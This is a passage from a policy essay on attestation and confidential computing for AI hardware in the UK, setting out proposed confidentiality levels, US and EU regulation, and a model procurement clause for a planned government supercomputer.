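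Baker also wants companies to monitor agents as they run, which would be awkward to combine with a requirement for TEEs. The Confidential Computing Consortium points out that many monitoring tools read a program's memory from outside, which a TEE is designed to prevent. A law that required both would have to allow monitoring software inside the TEE, and attestation would have to cover that software too.

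### "Confidential AI" levels

The consortium asked NIST for a standard called "Level X Confidentiality", under which an AI provider "technically cannot see user data". It expects the standard to encourage the use of AI in government and defence. The proposal does not define the levels or explain how to test them.

A government label that rates services by level could help buyers. A hospital can't easily judge a list of firmware measurements, but it could ask for a service at a certain level. Vendors could also keep their own report formats, so a government could introduce the label before those formats converge.

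However, the consortium's wording is too strong. In its reply to NIST, it concedes that TEEs do not provide blanket protection against physical attacks, so a provider with access to the machine might still be able to see the data. A better definition would specify who the system keeps out and what access that person has. One level could cover an administrator working remotely. A higher level could also cover staff inside the data centre, and would require guarded sites and a register of machines as well as attestation. Neither level could exclude the chip's manufacturer, because attestation relies on its keys and firmware.

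The levels would also need expiry dates. A service on AMD's Milan processors might have earned the lower level before Shen and Qin's software attack, but it should have lost the level afterwards.

### The United States and the European Union

The US has the most direct influence over this technology because AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are American companies. It can also act through guidance from NIST. NIST's reports are not binding on most companies, but vendors often follow them because federal agencies do. Its recent work on AI agents and confidential computing, a request for information and a draft report, does not require a common format. The pressure for location checks comes from a separate concern with exports. If Washington puts that concern first, vendors could work on tracking chips before they make their attestation reports interoperable.

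The EU relies more on law. In its reply to the British government, the Confidential Computing Consortium named the EU's AI Act and its digital resilience rules for banks among the reasons customers adopt confidential computing. The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies more directly to vendors. From December 2027 it requires manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU to provide security updates, normally for at least five years, and to publish information about the flaws they have fixed.

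The Cyber Resilience Act could make one part of a British scheme cheaper, although it does not prescribe an attestation format. Vendors will have to publish much of the information about firmware flaws for European customers anyway, and Britain could ask for it in a signed, machine-readable form.

### The £750 million supercomputer as a test

The planned supercomputer will combine different kinds of AI chip in one system, so it would be an unusually good test of a common attestation scheme. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to organisations that might host the machine, describes a "spine" of general-purpose hardware from an established vendor, with modules of specialised chips attached. The first phase is due to open in early 2028 and the full service in the financial year 2029/30.

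The machine's likely users have secrets to protect. Its operators will offer it to researchers, small companies and public bodies. One company has already used Isambard-AI, another machine in the same programme, to train models on CT scans for lung cancer diagnosis. Fractile's founder, Walter Goodwin, expects the AI Security Institute to use the new hardware. A developer that let the institute test an unreleased model there would want proof that nobody could copy the model's weights.

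Neither the AI Hardware Plan nor the notice to hosts mentions attestation. The notice calls for two security certifications, ISO 27001 and Cyber Essentials Plus, and for an enhanced version of the government's Cyber Assessment Framework that covers access control, monitoring, staff training and incident response. These apply to the organisation and its facilities, and none would show a user which firmware was on the chip processing their data.

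The three chipmakers already have their contracts, so adding attestation to the first modules might require a negotiated change. But the budget includes another £250 million for specialised chips in the second phase, as well as the spine. A clause for those contracts could read:

1. **Evidence.** Every processor and accelerator must produce signed evidence on request. The evidence must include a nonce chosen by the buyer and cover all updatable firmware and security settings.
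2. **Format.** The supplier must deliver the evidence in the wrapper defined by RFC 9999. It must publish a full specification of the format and open-source software that checks it, or use an EAT profile named by the buyer.
3. **Connections.** The supplier must enable a verifier to confirm which accelerators are connected to which processor.
4. **Reference values.** The supplier must publish signed reference values on the day it releases any firmware, and a dated statement of whether each version has a known serious flaw.
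5. **Continuity.** The supplier must provide certificates, status data and security updates for the working life of the machine. The buyer may keep copies. The supplier must give two years' notice before ending any of these services.
6. **Compromise.** The supplier must tell the buyer within 72 hours if it learns that someone has stolen an attestation key or can forge evidence.
7. **Control.** The supplier must disclose any function that can locate, restrict or disable a chip remotely, and must not use it without the buyer's written consent unless the law requires it.
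8. **Acceptance.** The buyer will withhold 10% of the price until an independent verifier accepts a correct machine and rejects one with outdated firmware, one with a substituted accelerator and one that replays old evidence.

The acceptance test is the most important item. It guards against a repeat of the US military's experience with TPMs, because a supplier that must pass a test before receiving full payment can't postpone the checking. The format item lets an established vendor keep its existing report, because the contract is too small to make NVIDIA redesign its own. A new chipmaker could more easily adopt the named profile from the start.

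Some bidders would object to the continuity clause because it commits them to years of work after delivery, and they would raise their prices. Others might be unable to meet the connections clause because the standards for it are incomplete. The buyer could accept a supplier's own method if it passed the substitution test. If a module failed, the buyer could keep the 10% and bar sensitive data from the module, while still letting researchers use promising hardware for public work.

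The government would also have to decide who writes the clause. The department that announced the chip contracts is responsible for business and science, while the AI Security Institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office and the National Cyber Security Centre is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Officials would need to agree on the wording before the £250 million tender opens, because adding the clause later would mean paying suppliers to change chips they had already designed.
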